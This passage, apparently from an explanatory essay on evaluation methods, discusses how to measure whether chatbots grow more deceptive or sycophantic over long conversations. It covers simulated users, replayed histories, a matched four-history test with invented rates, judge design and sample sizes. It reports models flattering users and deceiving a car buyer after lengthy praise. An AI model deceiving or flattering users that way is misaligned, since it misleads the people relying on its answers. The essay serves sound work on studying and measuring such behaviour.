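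Some results on simulated users are more encouraging. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators given detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for human evaluators. Pulipaka and colleagues tested three assistants with three different simulators and found that each assistant's sycophancy rate hardly changed from one simulator to another. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, for example, stayed between 67% and 72%. Their simulated users follow a plan, which may be why the choice of simulator mattered so little.

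Training on real messages also makes simulators more convincing. For *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a separate simulator for each of five volunteers, using roughly 700 to 860 of that person's messages to role-playing chatbots. When a judge model had to pick the human message from a pair, it chose the trained simulator's message 56% of the time, compared with 24% for an ordinary model given instructions and a user profile. However, a simulator that sounds like someone may still react differently from them to a false statement.

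Most of this evidence comes from short conversations. Liu and colleagues stopped all their simulations after ten turns, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) reports that most current simulators cover only a few sessions. Before relying on a simulator for a forty-turn test, an evaluator could give it the first 5, 20 and 39 turns of real conversations and compare its next message with the real one, as Huang did.

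### Replayed or on-policy histories

Even if every model gets the same replayed history, the comparison may be unfair because the earlier replies could suit some models better than others. Zhu and colleagues tested this with five real role-playing conversations of more than 20 turns. They kept the users' messages and the plot the same but rewrote the chatbot's side twice, once in vivid, specific language and once in generic, repetitive language. Four models then continued both versions.

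The continuations averaged 4.64 out of 5 for role-playing quality after the vivid version and 4.30 after the generic one. The gap was 0.57 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.10 for GPT-5.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the vivid version and below it after the generic one. The study didn't measure deception, but a deception ranking could change in the same way if some models are more easily influenced by another model's dishonest replies.

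Letting each model write its own history avoids this problem, but the conversations then diverge, so one model may be asked about winter range after a frank discussion of batteries and another after thirty turns of praise. Because this difference is part of how the models behave in use, on-policy histories are better for estimating the rate of deception in use, while replayed histories are better for finding out why a model's answers change. In deployment simulation, using a closely related model's histories changed most rates only modestly.

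### A matched test with four histories

An evaluator could measure the drift effect and find its cause by asking the same question after four conversation histories. The rates here are invented to match the earlier car example.

| History before the question | Deception rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Neutral text, as long as the chat | 4% |
| The chat, with the model's replies replaced by neutral text of equal length | 8% |
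| The full, meandering, benign chat | 15% |

The differences between these rates have separate meanings:

- The neutral text adds 1 point to the rate with no history. This is the effect of length.
- The chat with replaced replies adds another 4 points. This is the effect of the buyer's messages and of the conversational format.
- The model's real replies add another 7 points. This is the effect of what the model itself said earlier.

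Together the parts make up the full drift effect of 12 points. This breakdown is not unique, because the parts can interact. For example, the model's praise may matter only because the buyer has said how much she loves the car. The evaluator could check this by adding a condition that keeps the model's replies but replaces the buyer's messages. A neutral conversation with the same number of turns would separate the effect of the format from the effect of what the buyer says.

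The question has to make sense without any history, and the model should usually answer it correctly in an empty chat. The history should contain no new evidence about the answer. In the original car conversation, the first reply gives the correct answer, so replacing it would remove a useful fact along with the cheerful tone. The evaluator should therefore leave out that exchange and start the history with the messages about the commute.

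The closest existing design comes from Li and colleagues, who replaced models' replies with "Acknowledged", though they measured task performance rather than deception. Replacing the replies led to success in 303 of the 595 conversations in which the model had failed a pass-or-fail task, and to failure in 195 of the 1,329 in which it had succeeded. An average can hide such opposite effects, so an evaluator should report how many chats made the model more deceptive and how many made it less so, as well as the average.

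The design is also unrealistic because the buyer's messages stay the same even when the replies they respond to are gone. She may thank the chatbot for advice it no longer gives, where a real buyer would have written something else. The comparison therefore measures only the earlier replies' direct effect on the model, not any effect they had by changing what the buyer wrote.

Small differences in wording can spoil the comparison, as they did in the sycophancy benchmark that Gupta and colleagues examined. They sampled 20 replies to each question because a model that gives in 20% of the time would appear never to do so if researchers looked only at its most likely reply. One reply isn't enough even at the least random setting. When Li and colleagues used that setting to rerun the most influential replacement from each of 60 conversations, only 43 of the replacements had the same kind of effect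 in all three runs.

### What the judge should see

In the matched test, the judge model should be given only the question, the reply and a list of the relevant facts. Without the conversation history, it can't rate a reply as more deceptive just because it followed the long chat. The list should include everything the reply needed to mention, so that the judge can also catch omissions.

A judge can score the same reply differently depending on the history it sees. Zhu and colleagues had models write continuations of the vivid and generic versions, then swapped the histories shown to the judge. On average, a continuation scored 0.16 points lower when the judge saw the vivid history, perhaps because the continuation looked weaker by comparison. Changing the continuation had a larger effect, 0.49 points, so most of the original difference came from what the models wrote.

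A representative sample needs a different approach, because a judge that hasn't read the earlier conversation often can't understand a real message and, as the results from *LH-Deception* suggest, may miss deception that depends on earlier turns. The evaluator could have one judge read the full history and another read only the facts and the last exchange, then ask people to label a sample of the cases where the judges disagree.

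Small judging errors also matter more when deception is rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In the earlier example, about 12 of 10,000 replies are deceptive, and a judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of honest replies would add about 50 false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags honest replies more often in long transcripts, the extra false alarms will look like drift.

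### Privacy and cost

The longest real chats are the most useful for studying drift, but they are probably the hardest to make anonymous. Over forty turns, the car buyer might mention her employer, her commute and her debts, and removing these details could change how a model responds. Developers can run tests on private logs and publish only the rates, as OpenAI did, but outsiders then have to trust the results. Researchers can also release conversation identifiers, labels and code without the users' messages, as Huang plans to do. Paying volunteers to donate long conversations would be more open, but people who agree may use chatbots differently from those who refuse.

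Replaying an existing history takes much less compute than creating a new one. A model processes roughly 18,000 tokens to write only the fortieth reply, but about 350,000 in total to write all forty. Creating a history also requires a simulated user to process the conversation.

The number of replies needed depends mostly on how rare deception is. An evaluator needs about 85 independent replies per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 15%, but about 23,500 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. At the larger sample size, the model would have to read more than a billion tokens to test four conditions, three of them long.

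She could save money by asking many different questions after the same history, but the answers would be correlated, so the design effect would cancel some of the savings. She could also choose questions on which the model is more often deceptive. That makes drift easier to detect, but the result would apply only to questions like those. She should choose them using one set of replies and measure drift on another, since questions picked for an unusually high rate of deception will tend to show a lower rate when she asks them again.
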